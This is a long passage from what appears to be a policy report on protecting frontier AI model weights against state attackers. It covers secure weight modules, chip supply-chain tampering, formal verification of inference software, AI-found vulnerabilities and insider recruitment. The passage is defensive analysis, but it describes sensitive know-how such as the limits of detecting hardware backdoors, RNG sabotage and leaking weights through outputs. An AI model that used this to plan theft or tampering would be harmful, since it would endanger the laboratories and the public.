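Gekker and colleagues call RAND's device a secure weight module, and in 2026 it is still a proposal. They argue for building it from scratch instead of improving existing TEEs. Even the best TEE depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. A secure weight module would have no operating system, drivers or general-purpose instructions, only circuits that carry out a short list of functions. The short list would also make composition attacks much harder, because the host would have very few functions to combine.

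In this design, one part of the chip's memory holds the weights, which the laboratory can write only once, and the other part holds the inputs, intermediate results and answers. Fixed pathways between the two let the weights take part in a calculation but not cross into the second part. A separate monitor raises an alarm if the chip does anything other than a valid operation. The chip might be simple enough to prove mathematically that its main protections work, which is probably impossible for an ordinary GPU with billions of transistors.

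This chip performs only inference, whereas the design RAND described in 2024 would also support fine-tuning. Its memory accepts weights only once, which leaves little room for changing them. This removes most of the danger from gradients. It also means the laboratory has to do all its training elsewhere, so a secure weight module would protect a model in service but not the isolated network where the model was trained.

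Gekker and colleagues divide the work into the chip, an interface that resists extraction, a specification for tamper resistance, and a system for attestation and keys. The last is partly a political choice. With today's TEEs, the chip maker usually controls the keys, so there is a single company for an intelligence service to infiltrate or a government to pressure. A module could spread that control among several parties, but someone would have to choose them.

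The only published timescale covers one part of the problem, tamper resistance against states. Leading firms estimate this would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, according to Gekker and colleagues, who expect the complete module to be several years from production. Heat may be one difficulty. A maker can seal a small HSM in a solid block because it uses little power, but a large AI chip can draw a kilowatt or more, and every pipe that carries heat out of the casing is a possible way in for an attacker.

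A convincing prototype would have to keep the weights inside even when an attacker controls all the software around it. It would also have to detect an attempt to open it and respond before the attacker could read anything. Gekker and colleagues want it to run large models with less than about 10 per cent loss of performance, since laboratories would be reluctant to use a much slower device. Engineers must be able to update its firmware and replace its keys without interrupting attestation. Its error reports must help them diagnose faults without revealing any weights.

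Testing a prototype against an OC5 attacker would also be difficult. Gekker and colleagues say that no commercial security-testing service can fully simulate an operation of that class, so a module that passed every commercial test might still fail against a state. Even if the module protected the weights, customers would still receive the model's answers, which a rival could collect to train an imitation. Gekker and colleagues consider that problem unsolved for many uses of AI.

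## Can anyone be sure the chips were not tampered with before delivery?

No existing test can rule out a backdoor in a chip as complex as an AI accelerator (a GPU or a similar chip built for AI). Attestation, encrypted memory and tamper-proof casings all depend on the chip arriving as its designers intended. Thiergart and colleagues point out that someone who can alter a chip during manufacturing can add a backdoor that bypasses all of these protections. A laboratory can still make tampering harder and limit what a tampered chip could achieve.

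### From the design to the loading dock

An accelerator begins as code that describes its circuits. Engineers turn the code into a layout using software from a few companies, and fill in parts of the design with ready-made blocks licensed from other firms. A factory makes masks, which work like stencils, and uses them to print the layout onto silicon wafers. Another plant joins the finished processor to stacks of fast memory in a single package. Assemblers mount the packages on boards and build the boards into servers, then load the firmware and ship them.

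*NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023) reports the consensus of 27 experts on where an adversary could corrupt a custom chip made for the US military. The last column of the table gives their ratings, which do not cover every step.

| Step | Where it mainly happens | What a state could do | Panel's risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|
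| Design and design tools | United States, with teams in Israel, India and elsewhere | Recruit an engineer, or corrupt a tool or a licensed block | High |
| Masks and wafers | Taiwan, with some production in Arizona | Alter the layout before printing | Medium to low |
| Memory | South Korea, with some in Japan and Taiwan | Alter the control circuits in the memory stack | Not rated |
| Packaging and chip testing | Taiwan | Add a component, or pass a chip that should fail | High |
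| Boards and servers | Taiwan, Mexico and the United States, with many parts from China | Add or swap a part | Not rated |
| Firmware and settings | United States and Taiwan | Plant code, or steal the key that signs it | High |
| Shipping | Several countries | Open the crate | Not rated |

The panel gave the wafer factory a low risk rating, although most public worry is about chips made abroad. Modern factories are highly automated and measure tiny variations at every stage, so the panel thought it would be extremely difficult to change a chip there unnoticed. But a change to the design goes through the factory as a normal part of the order and ends up in every chip. The panel complained that past efforts had concentrated on the factory and neglected the riskier steps.

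This reasoning is convincing if the manufacturer is honest, but weaker if a government can compel the manufacturer, which also runs the checks. In 2026, the GAO, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, still described the United States as reliant on other countries for semiconductors.

### What states have done

The Crypto AG operation is the best-documented case of a state corrupting equipment at its source. According to a CIA history that journalists obtained in 2020, the CIA and West German intelligence bought the Swiss company in 1970. It sold cipher machines, many with weakened encryption, to more than 120 countries. RAND lists the operation as both a supply chain attack and an intentional backdoor. The weakness was part of the design, so a customer who compared a machine with its official plans would have found that they matched.

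Interception during shipping is also well documented. A 2010 NSA document, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014, describes staff in one unit diverting routers and servers bound for foreign targets. The staff opened the boxes, installed implants, repacked the equipment and sent it on. The document calls these operations some of the unit's most productive.

AI servers have been targets too. Reuters reported in August 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge, that US authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips to detect smuggling to China. Some of the trackers were inside the servers. They were meant to enforce export rules, not to steal data, but whoever placed them had the access a spy would need.

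In 2024 Israel showed that altered electronics can pass an inspection. It sold Hezbollah thousands of pagers with explosives hidden in the batteries. Hezbollah put the pagers through airport scanners and found nothing suspicious, according to Reuters.

The most famous accusation of hardware tampering by China remains disputed. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2018 that Chinese agents had added tiny chips to server boards made by the American company Supermicro. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied it, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt them. Bloomberg stood by the story and published a longer version in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced an altered board. RAND refers only to alleged Chinese attacks on computer hardware.

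These cases show that states tamper with equipment when they can, and have mostly used easier methods than altering silicon. None of the cases involved a malicious circuit inside a leading-edge processor.

### What the specifications ask for

RAND's SL5 measures require hardware to come only from closely vetted makers, and RAND suggests a short list from the national security community. Its SL4 measures, which also apply at SL5, include an audit of the source code behind all hardware. RAND calls GPUs and network cards a particularly large gap, and these are the parts an AI data centre has most of.

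Thiergart and colleagues require an inventory of every direct supplier, recording what it provides, which system uses it and how critical it is. Contracts must pass the security rules down to subcontractors, and checks must extend to fourth- and fifth-party suppliers. Outside hardware developers are assigned to the same five vetting tiers as the laboratory's staff. A single customer would struggle to impose this vetting on thousands of engineers at a chip maker that has more orders than it can fill.

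GAO (2025) found that the US Department of Defense relies on more than 200,000 suppliers and has little insight into the vast majority of them. Nevo proposes that the US Commerce Department track AI components from the factory to the data centre, including their shipping routes and handling, to find the points where someone could tamper with them.

The draft calls for X-ray examination, materials analysis and electrical testing of delivered hardware before first use and periodically afterwards. These checks are in addition to sample tests of the chips' security features, which the laboratory and the maker must agree on before the design goes to the factory (tapeout).

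### Why a clean sample proves little

Checking a sample of chips works well for ordinary manufacturing defects, which occur more or less at random and show up in use. It is less reliable against sabotage, because a saboteur can choose which chips to alter and when the fault appears.

If a state altered 10 chips in a delivery of 100,000, a laboratory that tested 1,000 at random would have only about a 10 per cent chance of picking even one of them. For a 95 per cent chance, it would have to test about 26,000. The most thorough tests destroy the chip, so at $30,000 each, the laboratory would lose $780 million worth of chips.

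If the fault is in the design, every chip has it, so the sample will include it. The tester then has to trigger it. A malicious circuit might do nothing until it receives one particular 64-bit number. Trying every possible number at a billion a second would take 585 years, and the tester doesn't know that the trigger is a number. A chip could also pass the draft's firmware test by rejecting all unsigned firmware except the attacker's.

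X-rays are better at finding additions to a circuit board than changes inside a chip. Ordinary inspection machines can show an extra component or a suspicious solder joint, but they can't resolve transistors. In 2024 a team in Switzerland used a particle accelerator to image a sample from a commercial chip in three dimensions at a resolution of 4 nanometres, which is fine enough to see the wiring. However, the sample was only a few thousandths of a millimetre across.

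### Searching silicon for malicious circuits

In 2016 a University of Michigan team built a processor with a backdoor about the size of one logic gate, the basic building block of a digital circuit. Ordinary test programs did not trigger it. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues described how to sabotage a random number generator without adding any circuitry. Altering the chemical treatment of a few transistors makes the generator produce predictable keys while still passing its own tests. Another team later showed that an electron microscope can reveal such changes, but only if the examiner looks for them specifically.

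The most encouraging result comes from a team led by Endres Puschner at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy. The researchers photographed four chips with an electron microscope and compared the images with layouts in which colleagues had secretly made 40 small changes. They found 37 of the changes and missed three, all on the chip made with the newest process, 28 nanometres. They caught every change on the other three chips, made with 90-, 65- and 40-nanometre processes. They also raised about 500 false alarms among some 1.5 million standard cells, the small blocks from which designers assemble a chip.

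For a modern accelerator, the false alarms alone would be a serious problem. Nvidia's Blackwell GPU has 208 billion transistors. If a standard cell averages about ten transistors, Blackwell has nearly 14,000 times as many cells as the four test chips combined. The same error rate would produce about seven million false alarms, and someone would have to explain each one. Blackwell's features are also much smaller than those on the chip where the team missed changes.

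The method also requires the maker's layout files, which a laboratory buying finished chips doesn't have. Even the US military has had trouble getting complete files. Coleman writes that when it had a chip built for military GPS receivers, suppliers' confidentiality agreements kept critical blocks out of the files, so reviewers could not fully rebuild and check the design. Matching a chip to its layout also would not reveal a backdoor in the layout itself. RAND's SL5 list partly addresses this by requiring formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design behaves as specified, but only for key components.

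### The Trusted Foundry

The US government has spent two decades trying to buy chips it can trust. In 2004 the Defense Department and the NSA started the Trusted Foundry programme with IBM. *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (Mak, 2015), testimony to Congress on behalf of the GAO, describes IBM as the only US-based company able to meet their needs for leading-edge chips. The programme later accredited other suppliers whose plants and staff had security clearances. There were 64 accredited suppliers by August 2014, but only IBM offered the advanced processes the department wanted.

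An advisory board warned in 2005 that the department had no overall plan for its chip supply. The department kept relying on IBM alone, and in July 2015 IBM finished transferring its chip plants to GlobalFoundries, a US-based company with foreign owners. IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take the business, according to Coleman. The Potomac Institute recounts that a government review of the deal led to a separate US subsidiary with its own security agreement. Mak told Congress that the plants had no near-term alternative.

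GlobalFoundries stopped developing 7-nanometre chips in 2018. Its 12-nanometre process received accreditation in March 2023, and Coleman's panel found no plan to accredit anything more advanced. Blackwell uses a Taiwanese process at least two generations ahead. The government has continued to work with GlobalFoundries under a ten-year contract worth $3.1 billion, the third of its kind, according to I-Connect007's *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract*.

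The programme mainly protects secret designs from disclosure. Coleman's panel noted that it assumes ordinary commercial practice keeps the chips free of tampering, but does not verify this. The panel wrote that it is reasonable to believe cleared staff have not sabotaged a chip, but impossible to prove it.

The Defense Department therefore turned to what it calls quantifiable assurance, which relies more on data than on people with security clearances. Factories already record what happens to each batch, and analysts can search those records for signs of interference, such as an unexplained delay. The department's Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) found the effort behind schedule. The department had missed a January 2021 legal deadline for new security standards, and the NSA had declined to help lead the work because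 it could not expand its capacity in time.

Coleman's panel liked the approach but objected to the name, because "assurance cannot be measured or quantified". Analysts can only weigh evidence. A pilot with three chip designs uncovered gaps in the design data and vulnerabilities that nobody had detected before. But it tested only the lowest of three assurance levels and left out packaging, one of the steps the panel considered riskiest. The department's version of the method also excludes off-the-shelf chips, the kind AI laboratories mostly buy.

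Policy has since moved towards combining the two approaches. The Department of Defense's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025) sets the current rules. Smith (2025) reports in *OUSD R&E Publishes New Guidance for Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* that the rules tell officials to weigh evidence such as test results, security features and suppliers. According to the chip company Rambus, accredited processes remain the default for custom chips unless a programme requests a waiver.

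Advanced chip production in the United States is also progressing. Intel (2026) announced in July that it had completed RAMP-C, a defence programme begun in 2021 to develop leading-edge manufacturing in the country. The programme paid Nvidia and others to run test chips on Intel's 18A process, and a follow-on, Secure Enclave, is worth up to $3 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel closes out the defense program that paid Nvidia and others*. But Nvidia's separate agreement with Intel doesn't commit Nvidia to making any of its own chips there.

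### One supplier, hundreds of thousands of chips

Despite its large budget, legal powers and cleared staff, the Defense Department could not get leading-edge chips from a source it fully trusted. An AI laboratory lacks those legal powers and needs newer chips in far greater numbers. Coleman's panel knew of no defence programme that had ever made chips with the aim of reducing risk regardless of cost, so SL5 would require a private company to do something the military has apparently never attempted.

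RAND's rule that devices be inspected, perhaps weekly, would also be hard to follow at this scale. A cluster of 300,000 accelerators with four to a server has 75,000 servers. If opening and checking each one takes an hour, inspecting them all weekly would require nearly 1,900 full-time inspectors. Each would have access to the hardware, so a foreign intelligence service might try to recruit them. Checking a random sample each week would be more practical, but would again risk missing the ten altered chips.

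Buying from a second chip maker doesn't solve this, because both brands of accelerator hold readable weights and an attacker can succeed by corrupting either one. This differs from using two encryption devices in a row, which protects a link if either device is sound. The second brand may also come from the same Taiwanese factory and use the same Korean memory. A second brand is more useful against sabotage, because the laboratory can run the same calculation on both and compare the results.

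### Could isolation make a tampered chip harmless?

A chip that secretly copies the weights still has to get them to the attacker. The draft requires encrypted links between accelerators, so a tampered cable, switch or network card would receive only encrypted data. A tampered accelerator could still read the weights.

The limit on outgoing data then applies to everything the accelerator sends, no matter who made the chip, so copying out the full weights would still take years. A hidden radio transmitter would have to get its signal through a shielded rack. An attacker who plants a fault during design does so years before anyone knows which model the chip will run, so the fault is more likely to be a general weakness that helps a later intruder than a circuit built to steal one particular model.

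This works well against the bulk theft of weights by hardware alone, but poorly against the theft of keys, which are short enough to fit within any practical limit on outgoing data. A chip that generates predictable keys, like the one Becker and colleagues described, doesn't have to send anything. The attacker can record encrypted traffic outside the building, or steal an encrypted drive, and work out the key. Isolation also does little against a chip designed to corrupt calculations or to fail on a certain date.

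The devices that enforce isolation could also be tampered with, but they are much easier to protect than the accelerators. A laboratory needs perhaps dozens of encryptors and data limiters, and a device that passes so little data doesn't need an advanced chip. The chip could have a simple design and be made with an older process such as 40 nanometres, where the Bochum team found every change. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the Trusted Foundry programme could supply some components, but private companies can use it only while working under a government contract.

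## Can the software be made small enough to trust?

Even a chip that hasn't been tampered with runs software, and one flaw in a critical program can expose the weights. A typical AI server holds tens of millions of lines of code, far too many for anyone to check completely. Most of that code doesn't need access to the weights, and a laboratory that removed it might be left with tens of thousands of lines. By late 2026, AI had made it much cheaper to search that much code for flaws, or even to prove that whole types of flaw are absent.

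### Why fifty zero-days are different from two

RAND's contrast between an attacker with 2 zero-days and one with 50 depends on flaws in the security tools. A virus scanner has to open suspicious files and an intrusion detector has to read hostile messages, and both often have wide access to the machine. Anthropic (2026) uses its Claude models to search open-source programs for flaws, and lists high-severity flaws in the ClamAV virus scanner and the Suricata intrusion detector.

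Suppose the weights are behind four layers of defence, and each zero-day has a one-in-ten chance of working against any given layer. An attacker with two zero-days has a 19 per cent chance of getting through one layer (1 − 0.9²) and about a 0.1 per cent chance of getting through all four. With 50 zero-days, those chances rise to 99.5 per cent and 98 per cent. Doubling the number of layers to eight would reduce the attacker's chance of getting through all of them only to 96 per cent. The real odds depend on the products involved, but adding layers of ordinary software is a poor defence against an attacker with a large stockpile of zero-days.

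Zero-days also last a long time. RAND cites its own 2017 research, which found a median of five years between an exploit developer finding a flaw and an outsider finding it. At that rate, a state that stopped looking would still have about 25 of its 50 zero-days after five years. Ablon's *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* puts the chance of someone else finding a particular flaw at 5.7 per cent a year, though the figure varies with the period examined. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that the collection of flaws was small and may not be typical, and that the study measured how often flaws became public, not how often a rival service found them and kept quiet.

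States add to their stockpiles in several ways. RAND cites reports that China hacks with the flaws it collects under its disclosure law. Chinese groups have also acquired flaws from the NSA's collection, including one called EpMe that they used for at least four years before anyone discovered it. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to report a flaw or keep it for its own use. A 2017 leak showed that the CIA had zero-days for phones, computers, routers and web browsers at the same time. Google's researchers have recorded an average of about 30 zero-days a year that attackers were caught using, so a stock of 50 is more than defenders worldwide usually detect in a year.

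### What lies between a question and the weights

When a question reaches an AI server, serving software such as vLLM puts it in a queue and breaks it into tokens. The serving software calls PyTorch, a library for building and running neural networks. PyTorch uses Nvidia's CUDA libraries to turn each step into GPU work, and a driver sends it to the GPU. All of this usually runs on Linux. Public line counts differ in what they include, so the sizes below are rough.

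| Component | Approximate lines of code |
|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 40 million |
| Nvidia's open-source kernel driver | 1 million |
| CUDA libraries | Not public, but several gigabytes when installed |
| Python and its standard library | 1 million |
| PyTorch | 2 to 3 million |
| Serving software such as vLLM | Several hundred thousand |
| Other packages these depend on | Several million |

A server uses only a small part of the Linux kernel, because most of the kernel is drivers for other hardware. But a tenth of the kernel would still be four million lines.

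Researchers have found serious flaws at almost every level since 2025. In April of that year, PyTorch's developers disclosed a critical flaw that let a malicious model file run an attacker's code even when it was opened with the option they had recommended for safety. The same month, vLLM's developers disclosed a flaw, rated at the maximum severity, in a feature that moves data between servers. In August, the security company Wiz showed that an outsider without a password could take over Nvidia's Triton serving software and potentially steal the models on it.

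In November 2025, Oligo Security found the same unsafe method of receiving data in serving software from Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, and in the open-source projects vLLM and SGLang. Developers had copied the code from one project to the next. A laboratory that ran two of these products as a precaution could have had the same flaw in both.

The lower levels are no safer. Anthropic's dashboard lists two flaws in Linux that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine, and a critical one in the OpenSSL encryption library. It also lists flaws in runc and Firecracker, which cloud companies use to keep customers' programs apart.

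Attackers can also tamper with code before a laboratory installs it. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) includes two relevant incidents in its list from a few weeks of late 2026. One was a supply chain attack on LiteLLM, a tool for routing requests to AI models. The other was a breach at Fireworks, a company that runs models for others. That breach affected Cursor, Notion and Uber.

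An air gap would keep outsiders from exploiting most of these flaws directly. But under the draft standard, requests still pass from the outer network into the Weight Enclave. Someone who had broken into a researcher's terminal could therefore send a malicious request to the enclave's serving software.

### Removing code

Security researcher Mark Dowd, quoted by RAND, says that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". The attack surface is all the code an attacker can reach, and Dowd means that a large one will always contain a usable flaw. Thiergart and colleagues therefore allow only the minimum necessary software in a Weight Enclave.

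Their rule that only approved, signed code may run there is a form of allow-listing, which blocks every program that hasn't been specifically approved. This prevents an intruder from installing new tools. But a signed program can still have flaws, and RAND notes that attackers can do damage by misusing code already on a machine. Allow-listing is therefore much more useful when few programs are approved.

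The list can be short because running one finished model is a simple task. PyTorch is large mainly because researchers use it to design and train many kinds of network. Andrej Karpathy's program llama2.c runs small versions of Meta's Llama 2 for one user on an ordinary processor, in about 700 lines of C. A real service would also need a stripped-down GPU driver, encrypted networking, fast arithmetic routines and code to share the work among many chips. All of that might fit in 50,000 lines, but this is a guess. The driver is the least certain part because a laboratory would need the chip maker's help to write it.

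A simple interface removes more code. RAND's SL3 measures already require programs that handle the weights to offer only simple forms of access and to use as little outside code as possible. If the enclave accepted only short lists of token numbers, an attacker would have few ways to exploit the code that reads them. Documents and images are much riskier because the programs that read them are complicated. Anthropic's list includes more than ten flaws in the office suite LibreOffice alone. The laboratory could convert files into tokens on a separate machine that has no access to the weights.

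Rewriting the remaining code in a safer language also helps. Linux and most other low-level software are written in C, which lets a faulty program read or write memory it shouldn't touch. Roughly two-thirds of the numbered public records on Anthropic's dashboard describe errors of this kind, most of which the language Rust prevents. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has a programme called TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) that aims to automate the conversion. Nevo proposes that DARPA build on it to harden AI companies' core software and replace insecure components with verified ones.

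Rust doesn't prevent mistakes in a program's logic. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model found a way to forge security certificates by exploiting a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library. An attacker could have used a forged certificate to host a convincing copy of a bank's website. The library was checking certificates incorrectly, and a faithful translation into Rust would have kept the mistake. Rust programs can also switch off some of the language's protections, and drivers often need to. One of the memory errors in Suricata appears to be in its Rust code.

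### What the seL4 proof guarantees

Formal verification checks that a program works in every case, not just the ones someone tested. The best-known example in software is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system. It shares out memory and processor time and keeps programs apart, while drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs.

seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly, the language closest to the processor's own instructions, at the time of its original proof, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it at UNSW Sydney. The proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C and was itself 200,000 lines long, written by hand and checked by computer. The project took about 25 person-years. About 12 of them went into verifying the kernel itself, and much of the rest went into research and tools that later projects can reuse.

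The proof rules out buffer overflows and other common errors in C programs. Further proofs cover the binary code that the processor runs, and show that the kernel stops programs from reading or changing each other's data without permission. According to seL4's *Fact Sheet*, the proofs have grown to 1.3 million lines, and nobody has found a violation of the verified properties since 2009. The developers check that the proofs still hold whenever they change the verified code.

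Heiser (2026) describes the seL4 kernel as bug-free in a strong sense, but "subject to assumptions". The seL4 project advises anyone worried about the proof to "be worried about the assumptions" behind it. The project lists assumptions about the assembly code, start-up code, machine interface, hardware and direct memory access (DMA).

DMA is a particular problem for AI because GPUs constantly use it to read and write the computer's memory without going through the processor. The kernel can't directly control what a GPU does, so a faulty or malicious one could break the separation that the proof guarantees. A laboratory would need separate hardware, correctly configured, to restrict which memory the GPU can reach. The proof also doesn't cover the GPU's firmware, most of which only the maker can inspect.

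*Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, a July talk by Sison (2026), covers two further gaps. One is time protection, which means closing the timing side channels between programs that share a processor. The other is between the kernel and the programs running on it, since a proof about the kernel does not show that those programs are correct.

### From seL4 to a minimal inference system

The seL4 team verified about 300 lines of code per person-year, counting all 25 person-years of work, or 625 counting only the 12 spent on the kernel. At those rates, 50,000 lines would take between 80 and 170 person-years. At $500,000 per person-year, that is $40 million to $85 million, about the same as the reported cost of training GPT-4. PyTorch's three million lines would take between 4,800 and 10,000 person-years, so verifying the existing software this way is unrealistic.

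The lower figures are probably too optimistic as well. The seL4 team designed its kernel to be easy to verify. GPU programs are harder to reason about because a GPU runs thousands of calculations at once. The work of verification may also grow faster than the code. If it grew with the square of the code's length, 50,000 lines would take more than 500 person-years of work that few people have the skills to do.

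A laboratory could avoid much of this by running the inference program unverified in a compartment that seL4 isolates, with a small verified gate as the only way out. A gate of 3,000 lines would take 5 to 10 person-years at seL4's rate. The gate could enforce the format and quantity of answers, and the hardware limit on outgoing data would remain as a backup. An attacker who controlled the inference program could still hide pieces of the weights in the answers, but only as fast as the limit allowed.

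AI has made the larger job more realistic too. Researchers at MIT used AI agents to verify xv6, a small teaching kernel of 6,657 lines, close to the size of seL4. Their model of the machine includes DMA, interrupts and several processor cores working at once. They found 11 bugs in xv6. Another system, which combines a language model with conventional proof tools, proved up to 77.6 per cent of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4. That result is less impressive than it sounds because people had already done a large part of the work by dividing the problem into theorems.

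At seL4's original ratio of proof to code, 50,000 lines would need about 1.3 million lines of proof. Even if an AI agent discarded a thousand lines for every one it kept, its roughly 20 billion tokens would cost about $400,000 at $20 per million. Nobody would have to trust the AI, because a small proof checker confirms every step. People would still have to write the specification and examine the assumptions, which might take a few person-years instead of 80 to 170, though nobody has published such a project for a GPU system.

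People can't safely hand the specification over to AI in the same way. Even a correct proof is useless if the specification states the wrong property, and an AI that wrote both the code and the specification could leave the same gap in each. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked AI that writes more secure code fifth among priorities for AI security, and formal verification ninth.

### AI now finds flaws faster than people fix them

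*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, March 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, a number equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025. Claude had also found more than 500 zero-days in well-tested open-source software. In April, Anthropic introduced the stronger Mythos Preview and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, an effort to find and fix flaws before attackers could use them.

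Major organisations disclosed about 1,300 high- and critical-severity flaws in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos (Emberson, 2026, *Disclosed CVEs*). By 13 November, the year's total of publicly disclosed flaws had passed 100,000, more than double the figure for all of 2025 (Hendrix and Faler, 2026, *Bugmageddon?*). Testing with Mythos reportedly found flaws in secret US government systems too (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*).

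Repairs have not kept up with reports of flaws. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source developers by 22 May and knew of 97 fixes. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 fixes. The number of reported flaws not known to be fixed had nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Anthropic had 37,966 possible flaws on its list, but outside experts had reviewed only 6,376 of them.

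The quality of the findings is in dispute. Anthropic's reviewers confirmed 94.2 per cent of the flaws they checked. But *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries among the 7,349 in Anthropic's public ledger, and counted only 217 fixes. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, analysed 34 of the 45 reports he had received. He found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity. The headline totals therefore exaggerate the number of useful flaws, but even a tenth of Anthropic's list would be about 3,800, many times the 50 in RAND's example.

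Fixing flaws in a hurry can break systems. Hendrix and Faler describe outages at Microsoft, the NSA and other organisations in November that suggest this was happening.

### Does this favour the defender?

For most organisations, AI probably helps attackers more than defenders at present. An attacker needs only one working flaw, while a defender has to wait for a fix, test it and install it everywhere. The lists of unfixed flaws are also worth stealing, because an intelligence service that copied Anthropic's list could gain more zero-days in a day than it would otherwise collect in years.

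A laboratory building a Weight Enclave is in a better position because it can rewrite or delete faulty code itself instead of waiting for outside developers. It may also have a stronger model than any it has released, and can use that model to search its own software for flaws first.

How much such a search achieves depends on the amount of code. If software has one exploitable flaw per 10,000 lines, a 50,000-line system has about five, and repeated searches might find them all. At the same rate, a 50-million-line system has 5,000, and even a search that found 99 per cent of them would leave 50, which is the size of the stockpile the laboratory was trying to defend against.

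Defenders' searches may also shorten the life of the zero-days that states already hold. The 5.7 per cent yearly rate of rediscovery comes from a time when people did most of the searching, each in their own way. If attackers and defenders use similar models, they may find many of the same flaws, and each repair would be more likely to remove a flaw from a state's collection. No published measurement shows how much their findings overlap. A state with better private models, or one that paid someone to plant a subtle flaw, would still have flaws that the laboratory's search missed.

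## Who could be trusted near the weights, and how would they be vetted?

Even flawless software carries out the commands of the people who run it, so an intelligence service that recruits the right employee can get past walls, air gaps and verified code without a zero-day. Governments vet people for this kind of trust, but a private company can legally copy only part of what they do. An SL5 laboratory would therefore depend heavily on limiting what any one trusted person can do alone.

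### How states recruit insiders

RAND and Nevo both list five routes for human intelligence: bribes and cooperation, extortion, candidate placement, organisational leverage, and access that the organisation itself approves.

Bribing an insider can be cheap for a state. In 2022 a US jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter manager, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had received a luxury watch and $300,000. They also accused a colleague of looking up the data of more than 6,000 accounts for the Saudis, but the colleague left for Saudi Arabia before they could arrest him. An OC5 operation with a budget of $1 billion could pay more than 3,000 bribes of $300,000.

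Many recruitment attempts look innocent at first. The Chinese intelligence officer Xu Yanjun, whom a US court sentenced to 20 years in prison in 2022, arranged for a GE Aviation engineer to give a paid talk at a university in Nanjing and later asked for technical information. An engineer in that position has already accepted money and may have broken company rules, which makes it harder to report the next request.

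Money is also a less common motive than many people assume. Katherine Herbig, who studied 173 American spies for the US Defense Department, found that more than half of those who began after 1990 acted solely out of divided loyalties, while fewer than one in ten acted solely for money. A credit check would miss most of the first group.

A state can also pressure staff through their relatives abroad. US prosecutors have described Chinese officials threatening emigrants' families to make the emigrants return, and officials could use the same threats to demand files. China's 2017 intelligence law also requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work.

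North Korea has shown that a state can get its workers hired at foreign companies on a large scale. An Arizona woman sentenced in 2025 had helped North Koreans use stolen identities to get remote jobs at more than 300 US companies. The workers mainly wanted the wages. Requiring staff to work inside a guarded building would stop most such impostors, but not a qualified agent applying under their own name.

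Organisational leverage targets the company instead of one employee. An investor might ask for a technical briefing or recommend a candidate, and a large customer might insist on access for its own engineers. Staff may approve such requests because refusing them would be bad for business, so RAND's SL4 measures include vetting investors.

### Cases at AI and chip companies

The best-documented case at an AI company is Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) summarises the trial evidence. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account while secretly negotiating to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up. He later founded his own company and told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying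 and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a talent programme run by the Shanghai government.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stood, and Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the US government sanctioned his company and four entities linked to a Chinese start-up investor.

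The case is therefore evidence about insider theft, not about a top-priority state operation. It is still worrying that the uploads went on for almost a year at a company with one of the industry's strongest security teams, even though the theft was, in the judge's words, "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Two thousand pages of text would also fit easily within any of the proposed limits on outgoing data.

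The Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes a recorder that OpenAI staff found on 30 September in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. Someone had installed it about two days earlier and hidden it in toilet paper. Prosecutors charged an engineer, who had worked there since July 2025 and had no authority to attend meetings in that room, with unlawful interception of conversations, not espionage. These are allegations. If they are true, an ordinary employee could enter one of the company's most sensitive rooms, though a search found the device sooner than RAND's weekly inspections might have.

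Chip companies have had similar cases. In 2025, a Dutch court sentenced a Russian former employee of ASML, which makes chip-manufacturing machines, to three years in prison for passing technical information to Russia. The same year, South Korean prosecutors charged ten people over the transfer of Samsung's memory-chip technology to a Chinese rival. The prosecutors said one employee had copied out hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand, which no network monitor would have detected.

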